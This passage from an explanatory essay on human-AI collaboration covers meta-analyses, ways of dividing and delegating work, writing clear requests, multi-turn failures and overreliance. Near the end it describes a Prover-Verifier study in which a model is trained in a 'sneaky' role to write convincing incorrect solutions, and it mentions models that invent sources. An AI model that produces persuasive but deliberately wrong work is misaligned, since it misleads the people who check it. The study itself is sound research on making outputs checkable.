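Experiments show that people often make the result worse, whereas the rule treats the person as a checker who can only improve it. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, was for some time the standard summary of this evidence. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone.

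Whether combining people and AI helped depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations, but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment. In one set of experiments they describe, people classified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 69%, four points below the AI alone.

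The kind of task mattered too. Human-AI combinations lost 0.27 standard deviations on decisions between fixed options. They gained 0.19 on tasks that involved creating something, although with only 34 results, that gain could have been due to chance.

These findings apply mostly to systems in which the AI gives its input and a person then makes the final decision, which made up more than 95% of those studied. Only three of the experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average gain was 0.22 standard deviations, but the data were compatible with anything from a loss of 0.42 to a gain of 0.87. The analysis is therefore evidence against having a person second-guess a better AI, but it provides almost no evidence about dividing a task between them in advance. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) nevertheless concludes from it that human input tends to subtract value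 where the AI is stronger "unless the collaboration is deliberately designed". That exception may be right, but three experiments are too few to establish it.

The same researchers have since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to find, read and analyse the studies. By late October 2026 they had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people working alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results could be compared with an AI working alone, and in these the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. Removing outlying experiments reduced this gap to 0.20, but it remained significant.

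This time, combinations in which people and AI handled different subtasks did better, relative to the stronger partner working alone, than combinations that did not divide the work (P = 0.031). This is the most direct support so far for splitting tasks, but it is weak. The researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways. They call the finding exploratory and ask for controlled experiments.

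Participants in these studies may also have had too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the 74 papers behind the 2024 results, found tentative evidence that human-AI combinations performed better when participants learned whether their decisions had been right. The analyst gets this feedback every week, when the actual sales come in. Over a few months she could learn which of the assistant's figures to trust, which someone in a half-hour experiment without feedback could not do.

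If an AI is better at a decision than the person working with it, the evidence favours letting it decide alone, at least for average accuracy. A hospital or company might still keep a person involved to catch rare but terrible errors or to preserve the skill. Neither meta-analysis shows whether that works, since the experiments measured how people performed with the AI, not what they could do later without it.

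### Arrangements with less interaction

People can also contribute without seeing the AI's advice. Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2025), in *Five Degrees of Separation*, compared five arrangements using diagnoses that medical practitioners and students had made in four studies. Besides the person alone and the AI alone, they considered showing the AI's advice with the case, and making the person answer first and then reconsider after seeing the advice. In the fifth arrangement, which they call displacement, the person never sees the advice. If the AI agrees with the person's diagnosis, it stands. If not, a second person reads the case without knowing about the disagreement, and that reading decides. The percentages of correct diagnoses were:

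| Arrangement | Knee MRI | ECG | Spine X-ray | Endoscopy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 76 | 54 | 79 | 77 |
| AI alone | 80 | 70 | 78 | 82 |
| Advice shown with the case | 84 | 82 | not tested | not tested |
| Person answers first, then sees advice | 77 | 66 | 88 | 80 |
| AI brings in a second person | 87 | 63 | 89 | 85 |

Displacement had the highest accuracy in three of the four studies, though its lead on X-rays was negligible. On ECGs, which record the heart's electrical activity, it did worse than the AI alone.

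A short calculation explains the difference. Under displacement, the final diagnosis is right whenever at least two of the three judgments are right. If people are right with probability H, the AI with probability A, and their errors are independent, the chance of a correct diagnosis is

H × A + (1 − H) × A × H + H × (1 − A) × H

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where only the AI is right and the second person sides with it, and where only the first person is right and the second person agrees with them. For the knee scans, with H = 0.76 and A = 0.80, the formula gives 0.87, which matches the result. For the ECGs, with H = 0.54 and A = 0.70, it gives 0.64. A second person who is right about half the time is a poor judge of a dispute, so leaving the decision to the AI would be better.

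The comparison is less fair than it looks. Cabitza and colleagues simulated displacement by combining answers that people had already given, and nobody has shown that displacement works in a busy department. It also takes more labour, since the reader and the AI disagreed on 32% of the knee scans, so every hundred scans required 32 extra readings. Part of the advantage may come simply from asking another doctor. The usual arrangement, with advice shown from the start, appeared in only two of the studies and performed best in one of them.

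Displacement has one clear attraction for limiting dependence, since everybody reads every case unaided and so keeps practising. But in this version the first reader never hears when the AI disagreed, and so loses a chance to learn from it. A hospital could tell the reader about these disagreements at the end of the day.

The results also cast doubt on the advice that the analyst should write down her own total before looking at the assistant's. In both studies that tested the two orders, people who answered first ended up less accurate than people who saw the AI's advice from the start, perhaps because they stuck to their first answers. Answering first may still be worthwhile for the practice, but there is no evidence in these studies that it improves decisions.

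### Deciding before seeing the output

In most experiments, people judge an answer they have already seen. When they choose which parts of a task to hand to an AI, they must decide beforehand whether to let it act. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied both decisions in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. In one type of round, any player could interrupt a question to answer it, and a wrong answer shut out the whole team. Teams could let their AI teammates answer freely or mute them for the rest of the game.

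Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which gained 79% of the extra points that perfect foresight would have brought. But only 9% of the muting decisions came at the best moment. Another 73% came too late, often after the AI had lost the team points, and the remaining 18% came too early, by almost ten questions on average. Even attentive experts who saw every mistake found it hard to judge when to take the work back. A rule set in advance, such as muting an AI after its second wrong answer, might work better than waiting until the team loses patience, though Gor and colleagues did not test this.

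In the other rounds, teams answered on their own, saw suggestions from two AIs, and then gave a final answer. Their first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Choosing between the two AIs at random would have given 59.4%. Always choosing the correct AI when there was one would have given 77.6%, so teams were sometimes right when both AIs were wrong. They also became better at choosing between AIs that disagreed.

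This is a success for collaboration, but the conditions favoured it. The organisers commissioned questions on which people and AI would have different strengths. The agents used models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. First answers earned no points, so teams may not have tried very hard at them, and the 42.8% figure may understate how well they could do alone.

### Agents that work for hours

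Long-running agents make scoping harder because one request now covers many decisions. METR, which evaluates AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR put this length at up to 27 hours for public models on new tasks with checkable answers.

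The break-even rule can favour delegating a long task even at a success rate of one half, because doing the work by hand takes so long. Suppose that a 27-hour task, or 1,620 minutes, takes 60 minutes to specify and 120 to check. A caught error takes 400 minutes to repair, and a missed one loses 6,000. If the check catches 80% of failures, delegating takes 940 minutes on average and saves more than a day's work. If it catches 20%, delegating takes 2,620 on average, and the person should do the task alone. With long tasks, the decision can depend almost entirely on the check, and METR's figure comes from tasks whose answers are checkable. A market analysis or a plan for reorganising a department may have no checkable answer.

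Errors also compound over a long task. An agent that gets each of twenty steps right 97% of the time will complete all twenty correctly only 54% of the time, if the errors are independent and it never corrects itself. If it makes a mistake in step 3 and nobody checks the work until the end, it will have built seventeen more steps on that mistake. Handing the work back to a person to check after every fifth step would limit this to two steps.

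Too many hand-back points could cause a different problem. Mitchell and colleagues expect people who approve one action after another to stop paying attention. It seems better to put hand-back points where a mistake would become hard to undo. For example, if the retail chain let an agent order stock as well as forecast it, the agent could compare suppliers and draft orders without interruption, but would need approval before spending more than a set amount.

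The old levels of automation offer practical options for placing the orders, and the level can vary with the size of the order. At level 5 the agent waits for approval, so stock arrives late if the analyst is away. At level 6 it orders unless she objects within, say, two hours, so the order goes through without her review if she is away. At level 7 it orders and then reports, which is reasonable for small orders that the chain can cancel.

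Even companies that build these systems keep people involved in most of the work. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. This shows that handing over the writing of code is different from handing over the whole change. The 88% figure doesn't measure how much the human did, which could have been anything from one sentence of instruction to an afternoon of rewriting.

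Any division of work will need revision as models improve. METR found that the length of task models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months, which would make it ten times longer in a year. In *The Model Mastery Lifecycle*, Chignell, Chung and colleagues (2024) propose that people should supervise a model while it is clearly worse than they are, work with it as a partner when it becomes useful, and let it work alone once it is consistently better than experts. They place a "zone of uncertainty" between partnership and autonomy, where nobody is sure who should do what. They also warn that experts tend to conclude too late that a model is superior, that novices tend to conclude it too early, and that people without expertise are badly placed to supervise a model. A junior analyst should therefore not decide alone when the assistant is ready to take on more.

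A better model isn't always a reason to delegate more. Zinsli and colleagues point out that a stronger model's mistakes are harder to recognise. If a new assistant made half as many errors in the forecast, but the analyst caught only 20% of them instead of 80%, delegating would take an average of 27.4 minutes, up from 24.2.

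## Telling the AI what is wanted

After the analyst and her manager have decided what the assistant should do, the analyst still has to tell it. The assistant will make its own decisions about anything she leaves out, often without saying so.

### The parts of a clear request

A clear request gives the purpose of the work, any context the AI could not find out by itself, the constraints on how to do it, a standard for judging the result, and anything the AI should leave alone. On Monday 1 March, the analyst might type "Here's the sales export. Can you forecast next week?" This feels complete to her because she knows the rest. A clearer version would be:

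> Calculate a baseline forecast for the week starting Monday 8 March. The purchasing team will use it this afternoon to order stock, so give units for each product line. Garden furniture sales were low in early February because the warehouse was closed. Delete exact duplicate rows and list them. If a week is missing, tell me and don't fill it in. Try the same method on the last four weeks and tell me if it misses any of them by more than 10%. Don't adjust for promotions or holidays, because I do that myself.

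Each addition removes a guess:

| Part of the request | What she adds | Guess it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purchasing team will order stock from it | Whether to forecast units or revenue, and in how much detail |
| Context | The warehouse was closed in early February | That low sales meant low demand |
| Constraints | The dates, and rules for duplicate and missing data | Which seven days "next week" means, and what to do with a doubled week |
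| Standard of success | Within 10% on the last four weeks | How accurate the forecast has to be |
| What to leave alone | Promotions and holidays | Whether to adjust for them |

She would notice some wrong guesses at once. If the assistant forecast revenue, she would see currency signs in the table. But if it had already raised the figures for a spring promotion, the numbers would still look plausible, so she would add her own adjustment and the purchasing team would order for the promotion twice.

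The break-even rule shows when the longer request is worth the extra time it takes to write. With the earlier invented numbers, an error wastes an average of 92 minutes if her check catches 80% of errors. Three extra minutes of writing therefore save time overall if they make a correct forecast at least 3.3 percentage points more likely. If her check catches only 20% of errors, 1.2 points are enough.

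### What models do with the gaps

Researchers call a request underspecified if it leaves out something essential, so that several conflicting outputs would all satisfy it. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how well models fill such gaps. They drew up 60 requirements for three tasks: explaining code, advising travellers and writing product descriptions. Each prompt stated half of the requirements for its task, and they checked whether the outputs also met the other half.

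In 41.1% of cases, models met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time. That share was highest for formatting requirements (70.7%) and lowest (22.9%) for requirements that apply only under some condition, such as warning a traveller about the weather. The analyst's rule about missing weeks is one of these conditional requirements. She can easily forget to state it because it matters only when a week is missing, and a model is unlikely to supply it.

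A model may also stop guessing correctly what a user wants after it is updated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same models, compliance fell by more than 20% for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the rate for stated ones. For example, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was 48% less likely than the May version to produce text that readers could skim, unless the prompt asked for it. An assistant that has always deleted duplicate rows might therefore stop after an update, even though the analyst has changed nothing.

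Stating every requirement doesn't solve the problem. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, an open model, followed a single requirement 98.7% of the time, but with 19 requirements in one prompt the rate fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama. People also state requirements unnecessarily. Even without being told, models met 65.2% of the requirements taken from developers' existing prompts. It seems better to leave out ordinary advice about layout and use the space for exceptions and facts that only the user knows. These models are now old, and newer ones can probably follow longer lists. The finding about updates may matter more to the analyst, who sends much the same request every week.

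### How a model interprets a request

Developers try to train models to fill gaps in instructions sensibly. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, and Anthropic uses it in training. It lists several things Claude should consider when interpreting a request, including the user's immediate desires, final goals and implicit standards.

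Immediate desires are what the person is asking for, read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, while someone who wants an essay to flow better probably doesn't want new content. Final goals are the reasons behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs it notices, but not necessarily fix them. Background desiderata are standards the person might not think to mention, such as keeping the code in the same programming language.

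The analyst's immediate desire is a forecast for the right week. Her final goal is to have the right amount of stock, so the assistant should mention a doubled week even if she never asked it to check the data. A background standard might be that the table keeps the same layout as last Monday's. But the assistant cannot work out that the warehouse was closed in February, however well it interprets her request. A better model can work out more of the purpose and the usual standards, but private context still has to come from her or from records she lets it read.

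The constitution tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask for clarification "in cases of genuine ambiguity". It also says that Claude is more annoying and less useful when it asks more clarifying questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks. This is sensible, but it doesn't specify how ambiguous a request has to be before a question is worthwhile.

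### Asking or guessing

The answer depends on how much a question costs compared with a wrong guess. As a rough rule, the AI should ask when

q < (1 − g) × m

Here q is the time the question takes the user, g is the chance that the AI's guess is right, and m is the loss if it is wrong. Suppose a question takes the analyst one minute, and the assistant's guesses are right 90% of the time. If it picks the wrong layout, she needs three minutes to fix it, so the average loss from guessing is 0.3 minutes and the assistant should guess. If it wrongly adjusts for a promotion and nobody notices, the loss is 300 minutes. The average loss from guessing is then 30 minutes, so it should ask.

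If she is in a two-hour meeting, however, a question might hold up the work until she returns. The assistant could instead carry on and state its assumption at the top of the forecast. She can correct it when she gets back, so a wrong guess does much less harm.

Models have tended to guess what users want instead of asking. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to training that rewards each reply by itself, because a complete answer looks more helpful than a question. In one of the paper's examples, a simulated user wanted a function to split a text file into words. The model's function also put everything in lower case and removed punctuation and common words such as "the", which the user had not asked for. The user corrected some of this, but the final version was still wrong.

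They trained a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on how well whole conversations turned out, using simulated users. They then tested it on questions about short texts, some ambiguous and some clear:

| Model | Asked when the question was ambiguous | Answered directly when it was clear |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15% | 96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B before training | 16% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after training | 53% | 72% |

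The trained model asked about three times as many useful questions, but it also asked for clarification on 28% of the requests that needed none, and it still missed almost half of the ambiguous ones. Recognising which requests are ambiguous seems to be the hard part, since a model can easily learn to ask more questions.

Wu and colleagues also had 201 people write documents with one of three assistants: the original model, the original model with an instruction to ask clarifying questions, or the trained model. People using the trained model took 10.4% less time than those using the original and 15.6% less than those using the instructed model. So the instruction alone made people about 6% slower. One participant complained that the instructed model "asked me the same questions over and over". An analyst who adds "ask me if anything is unclear" to every request might have the same trouble,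 though current models are far more capable than the 8-billion-parameter Llama in this study. She could instead name the decisions she wants to make herself, such as what to do about a missing week.

### Requests spread over several messages

Many people start with a short request and add details as they think of them. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects the result in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. They took 600 instructions for tasks such as writing code or solving a maths problem and split each into pieces. Another AI played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

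Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction was split over several messages than when the model got it all at once. Models kept 95% of their original performance when they got all the pieces in one message as a bulleted list, so splitting the instruction did little harm by itself. Models mainly became less reliable. Their best attempts at a task were only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad attempts more than doubled.

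The researchers found that models answered too early and then stuck to their answers. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to have 60. A model that hasn't yet been told about the melting might answer three hours. When it is told, it may adjust that answer instead of starting again, and miss the correct answer of five hours.

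Laban and colleagues think their figures understate the problem, because real conversations are messier and may never supply every detail. They also counted a conversation as a success as soon as any answer was right, which gave models several attempts. But their simulated users mostly just supplied the next detail, whereas a real user can object to a strange answer. It is therefore hard to say whether people at work lose more or less than 39%.

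In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance over multi-turn conversations to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, rather than a lack of ability. A training experiment supports the view that models already have the ability, at least for school maths. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained small models to wait or ask while details were missing, but the models then tended to hold back too much. A second stage trained each model to follow the answers it had itself given to complete requests. This brought its maths scores when requests were split across a conversation to between 92% and 100% of its scores with the full request.

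Models from GPT-5 onward still have the problem, though less severely. When Laban's team repeated the test on them, the average drop in accuracy was 33%, down from 39%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10 to 20%.

Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, made the conversations harder. Their simulated users added details, changed details they had already given, and moved on from one task to a related one, over as many as seven messages. The percentages of tasks solved were:

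| Task | GPT 5.5, full request | GPT 5.5, changing request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, full request | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 99.0 | 80.5 | 98.0 | 82.0 |
| Database queries | 80 | 71 | 75 | 72 |
| Web-style research | 65 | 57 | 51 | 40 |
| Software engineering | 86 | 80 | 86 | 84 |

The drop in maths is striking because the problems are so easy for these models. The drop in software engineering is less certain because that test had only 50 tasks. GPT 5.5 solved three fewer and Gemini one fewer, which could be chance. Some other models scored zero, but several ran out of allowed actions, so we can't infer much from their scores about how well they understood the user.

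The 2025 advice to give the whole request at once, and to start a new conversation with a complete request if one goes wrong, therefore still holds. Starting again helps because the model's earlier wrong answers otherwise remain in the conversation. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59% when the details arrived one by one, 77% when the user repeated them all at the end of the same conversation, and 91% when it got them all in one fresh message. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human-AI Conversations*, a 2026 paper, found a similar effect in GPT-5.4 and two recent Chinese models. Resetting the conversation beat keeping its history in 33 of 36 comparisons, by an average of 15.9 percentage points.

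Talking to the assistant is still a reasonable way for the analyst to find out what she wants, since she may not know until she has seen a draft. She can then write a full request and open a new conversation for the forecast. Some follow-ups also cause no trouble. When Laban and colleagues gave two models a document to translate a couple of sentences at a time, quality did not fall, because each part could be translated on its own.

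Follow-ups that change existing work can also break parts that were already right. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) tested six older models on programming tasks whose requirements grew over eight messages. Depending on the model, something that had worked earlier stopped working in 40% to 73% of the tasks, and later messages rarely fixed it. If the analyst asks for one extra column in a finished forecast, she should say that the other figures must stay the same, then check that they have.

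### Inquiring and delegating

A request also influences the kind of help the AI gives. *Unpacking Vibe Coding* (Rinja, Oliveira and colleagues, April 2026) analyzed 9,709 messages that 110 undergraduates sent to a GPT-4o-mini assistant during an American course on artificial intelligence. The paper classed a message as inquiring if it asked a conceptual question, and as delegating if it told the assistant to do something or contained only pasted material, such as the assignment. More than half were delegating.

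The AI tended to answer inquiring messages with tutoring, which explained or gave examples without solving the task, and more often answered delegating messages with finished work. Cycles of inquiring, getting tutoring and inquiring again made up 5.6% of three-step sequences among the quarter of students with the highest grades and 3.6% among the quarter with the lowest. Cycles of delegating, getting a solution and delegating again made up 8.8% among the top quarter and 10.7% among the bottom quarter.

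These differences are smaller than the study's contrast between "productive" and "passive" students suggests. Even the top students went through the delegating cycle more often than the inquiring one. Across all 110 students, the types of request did not significantly predict grades. Students who received more explanations did have higher grades, and those who pasted in more assignment text had lower ones, but this may be because stronger students ask better questions. Some assignments also included instructions to use the chatbot, so not all delegation was a shortcut.

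The link between request and reply is less surprising, since someone who asks for an explanation expects one, but it still matters for the analyst. If she asks the assistant to "fix the baseline", she will probably get a corrected table, whereas asking why the baseline for garden furniture looks low may teach her how the closed warehouse affected it and help her recognise a similar gap next time.

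### Writing a request as thinking

Writing a request can make the user think through the task. To say what the forecast is for, the analyst has to know whether the purchasing team wants the most likely sales or enough stock to make running out unlikely. These are different numbers, and she may realise only while writing that she has never asked them which they want. To decide what the assistant should do about a missing week, she has to think about how the gap would distort an average. This takes time, and in Shen and Tamkin's coding trial some participants spent a good part of their time composing queries.

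The analyst may do less of this thinking as assistants need less instruction. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the reasoning model o3-mini guessed about a fifth more of the unstated requirements than Llama 3.3. Rinja and colleagues argue that when an AI can infer what students want from very little input, it takes over the work of formulating the problem. An assistant that remembers who uses the forecast and who handles promotions could produce the right baseline from a three-word prompt. The forecast would be as good as before, but the analyst would no longer practise working out what a forecast needs.

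A saved request has the same effect even without a better model. She thinks it through on the first Monday and pastes it in on the next fifty. Laban and colleagues suggest that users ask the model to consolidate everything they have said and take the result to a new conversation. This is convenient, but it also hands the model the job of working out what the request is. Clarifying questions leave more of the thinking to the user. If the assistant asks what to do about a missing week, she still has to decide, but she doesn't have to notice that a decision is needed, as she would when working alone.

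It is uncertain how much this matters, because these studies measured outputs, time and grades, not how well people could define a problem afterwards. A longer request is also not necessarily better, and an experienced analyst gains little from explaining duplicates yet again. A junior analyst could keep some of the practice without giving up the saved request. Before she builds her monthly forecast by hand, she could write down from memory what it is for and what might be wrong with the data, then check what she missed.

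## Making the AI's output checkable and getting people to check it

A clear request makes a correct forecast more likely, but the analyst still has to find the remaining errors. In the break-even rule, her chance of catching an error mattered about as much as the assistant's accuracy. That chance depends on how the assistant presents the forecast and on whether she checks it.

### Readable, persuasive and verifiable

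An output can be easy to read, persuasive or easy to verify without having the other two properties. Suppose the assistant writes that garden furniture sales should rise 12% next week because the weather is improving and customers are preparing for spring. The sentence is easy to read, and it's persuasive because the reason sounds plausible, but an analyst can't verify it without finding out where the 12% came from. A table of the last four weeks' sales, with row numbers and the formula for the average, is duller and not persuasive by itself, but she can verify it in a minute.

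To be legible, an output must be both readable and verifiable. Persuasiveness helps with neither, and it can do harm by making people as willing to accept a wrong forecast as a right one. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, notes that people often take an output's fluency, length and speed as signs of its accuracy. These are poor signs, because a model can write just as fluently when it is wrong.

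Besides attaching the source rows, the assistant can make its forecast easier to check by stating its assumptions. If it says, for example, that it treated the weeks when the warehouse was closed as missing, the analyst can reject that assumption if she knows it is false. The assistant can also give intermediate figures for each product line, which would show a doubled week as a sudden jump that a single total might hide. And it can mark the lines with the most erratic sales so that she knows where to spend her ten minutes.

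The break-even rule gives an estimate of the time this could save. In the earlier bad week, the assistant was right 70% of the time and the analyst caught only 20% of its errors, so delegating took 89.4 minutes on average, against 60 by hand. Suppose that source rows and a stated assumption about the bank holiday let her catch 60% of the errors. The average falls to 5 + 10 + 0.3 × (0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 300) = 58.2 minutes, and delegating is just worthwhile. The additions have to be short, because if they took her five extra minutes to read, the average would be 63.2 minutes and she should do the forecast herself.

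An experiment with web agents, which browse sites on a user's behalf, suggests that better evidence can save time. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) studied 96 agent runs and found that only about a quarter of the steps mattered for checking the answer. The rest were steps such as loading homepages and failed searches. Their tool picks out the pages the agent relied on, reopens them with the same filters and search terms, and highlights the evidence. An ordinary link often opens a page without those settings, so the user has to recreate them.

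In one study, 14 people checked an AI agent's answers to eight tasks, using either a verification tool or ordinary source links. Half of the answers were wrong. People who reached the correct answer took 130 seconds on average with the tool and 168 with the links. They were right in 82% of tasks with the tool and 75% with the links, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the agent was wrong, people using the tool still submitted a wrong answer about a third of the time. The tool clearly made checking faster, but it would take a much larger study to show whether it helps people catch more errors.

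The evidence on highlighting uncertain output is mixed. Passi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used an AI to research cars. Highlighting the words to which the model had given a low probability more than doubled the participants' accuracy. In a programming experiment, the same kind of highlighting made no significant difference, but highlighting the code most likely to need editing made programmers faster and their code better. A model can give a word a low probability just because it could have phrased the sentence differently. The analyst would benefit more from knowing which figures are likely to need changing.

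### Two measures of appropriate reliance

To find out whether a design helps, researchers have to measure appropriate reliance. Counting how often people agree with the AI isn't enough, since they may accept every answer it gives. Most experiments therefore have people answer a question, see the AI's answer, and then answer again.

Raees and Papangelis found that 10 of the 22 papers in their review used two measures that Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Relative AI reliance is how often people ended up right when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they ended up right when they were right at first and the AI was wrong.

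For example, someone might answer 100 questions with these results:

| First answer | AI's answer | Questions | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong | Right | 30 | 27 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

Her relative AI reliance is 27 out of 30, or 0.9, and her relative self-reliance is 4 out of 10, or 0.4. She took almost all the help the AI could give her, but she also gave up six correct answers because of its advice. Her overall accuracy doesn't show this. She got 81 questions right, up from 60 by herself, but only one more than the 80 the AI got alone.

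A person who accepted every AI answer would score 1 and 0 on the two measures and get 80 questions right. One who ignored the AI would score 0 and 1 and get 60 right. To score 1 on both, a person would have to recognise every case where only the AI was right and every case where only she was right, and she would then get 90 right.

Researchers can calculate these measures only if they know the correct answers and the person has answered first. Passi and colleagues also point out that most studies treat each output as entirely right or entirely wrong, whereas a forecast may be right for forty product lines and wrong for two.

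Open-ended writing may have no correct answer, so *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) measured how similar 47 people's writing was to an AI's suggestion. People who had seen a complete answer from the AI wrote texts closer to it in wording and sentiment. This shows that the AI's answer influenced their writing, but not whether it made the writing worse.

### Why explanations often fail

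In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, explanations made people accept more of the AI's answers, whether they were right or wrong, according to *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022). The study used tasks that people and the AI did about equally well, and the effect appeared even when people had written the explanations. Many designers had expected explanations to help people catch errors, since a bad reason should make a bad answer easier to spot.

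Vasconcelos and colleagues think the problem was the effort of checking explanations. In one task, participants answered questions about a text, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the text. People willing to do that much work could have answered the question alone, and the rest accepted the AI's answer. The researchers predicted that explanations would help when checking them was much easier than doing the task.

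In five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. In easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers just as often with an explanation as without one. In harder mazes, explanations reduced this overreliance, especially when they were easy to follow. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more money for a correct answer. Overreliance therefore seems to be partly a decision about whether checking is worth the effort, and designers can change that decision by making checking easier.

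Mazes are a favourable case, however, because a person can follow a line drawn through a maze in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. If the assistant explains that sales will rise because spring is coming, the analyst has no such quick check. She would have to study earlier springs, which is much of the work of making the forecast.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied the kind of answers that chatbots give. They asked 308 people eight factual questions each and showed them answers from an invented assistant called Theta, half of them wrong. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to three sources, some with both and some with neither. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta:

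| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations alone increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, but people with sources still accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. Kim and colleagues chose unusually hard questions, which fewer than half of people had answered correctly in a pilot. That explains why people who saw only the answer agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right.

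Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, participants answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked on a source, compared with 24% if they had sources but didn't click. They also spent about twice as long on questions where they clicked. People chose whether to click, so those who did may simply have been more careful. Some participants said that the presence of sources made an answer more credible. This did little harm here because the sources were real and mostly accurate, but it would be a problem with a model that invents sources.

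People also agreed with wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself, 70% of the time compared with 83% when it was consistent. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers had contradictions. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million. Kim and colleagues didn't assign the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have made people doubt the answers.

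The analyst could use this by asking for figures that should agree. If the assistant calculates the total from the product lines and again from the sales of each shop, the two totals will differ if one of them counts a row twice. They will still agree if the error affects both, such as when a week appears twice in the export. To find that error, she would still have to compare that week with the one before.

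### Training a model to be checkable

Users can ask for sources and intermediate figures, and developers can train a model to give answers that people can check. Ordinary training can make answers harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for getting school maths problems right. The model got more of them right, but its written solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

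The researchers then added a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the large model to play two roles. In the helpful role, it was rewarded for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it was rewarded for incorrect solutions that convinced the verifier. After each round, they trained a new verifier on the latest solutions of both kinds, so that it learned to catch the tricks that had worked before. A helpful solution therefore has to be easy to distinguish from an incorrect one written to convince the verifier.

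A solution is checkable if the verifier accepts it when it is correct and would reject an incorrect solution written to look like it. Training a model only to convince people would meet the first condition but do nothing to ensure the second, so the model's solutions could be persuasive without being checkable.

After this training, the model solved many more problems, and people could still judge its helpful solutions about as well as before. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". A user may still be better off accepting it. With the analyst's usual numbers, an assistant that is right 85% of the time and whose errors she catches 80% of the time takes up an average of 28.8 minutes of her time, compared with 39.8 minutes for one that is right 90% of the time but whose errors she catches only 20%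 of the time.

The method required problems with known answers, which a developer has for school maths but not for most office work. Training became unstable when the verifier was ten thousand times smaller than the main model, and a verifier of equal size did not become harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that a model could instead reason in whatever form works best and then write a separate, checkable solution, which might avoid the loss of accuracy. Developers also require legible work in the written rules they train models on.

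### Checking hours of an agent's work

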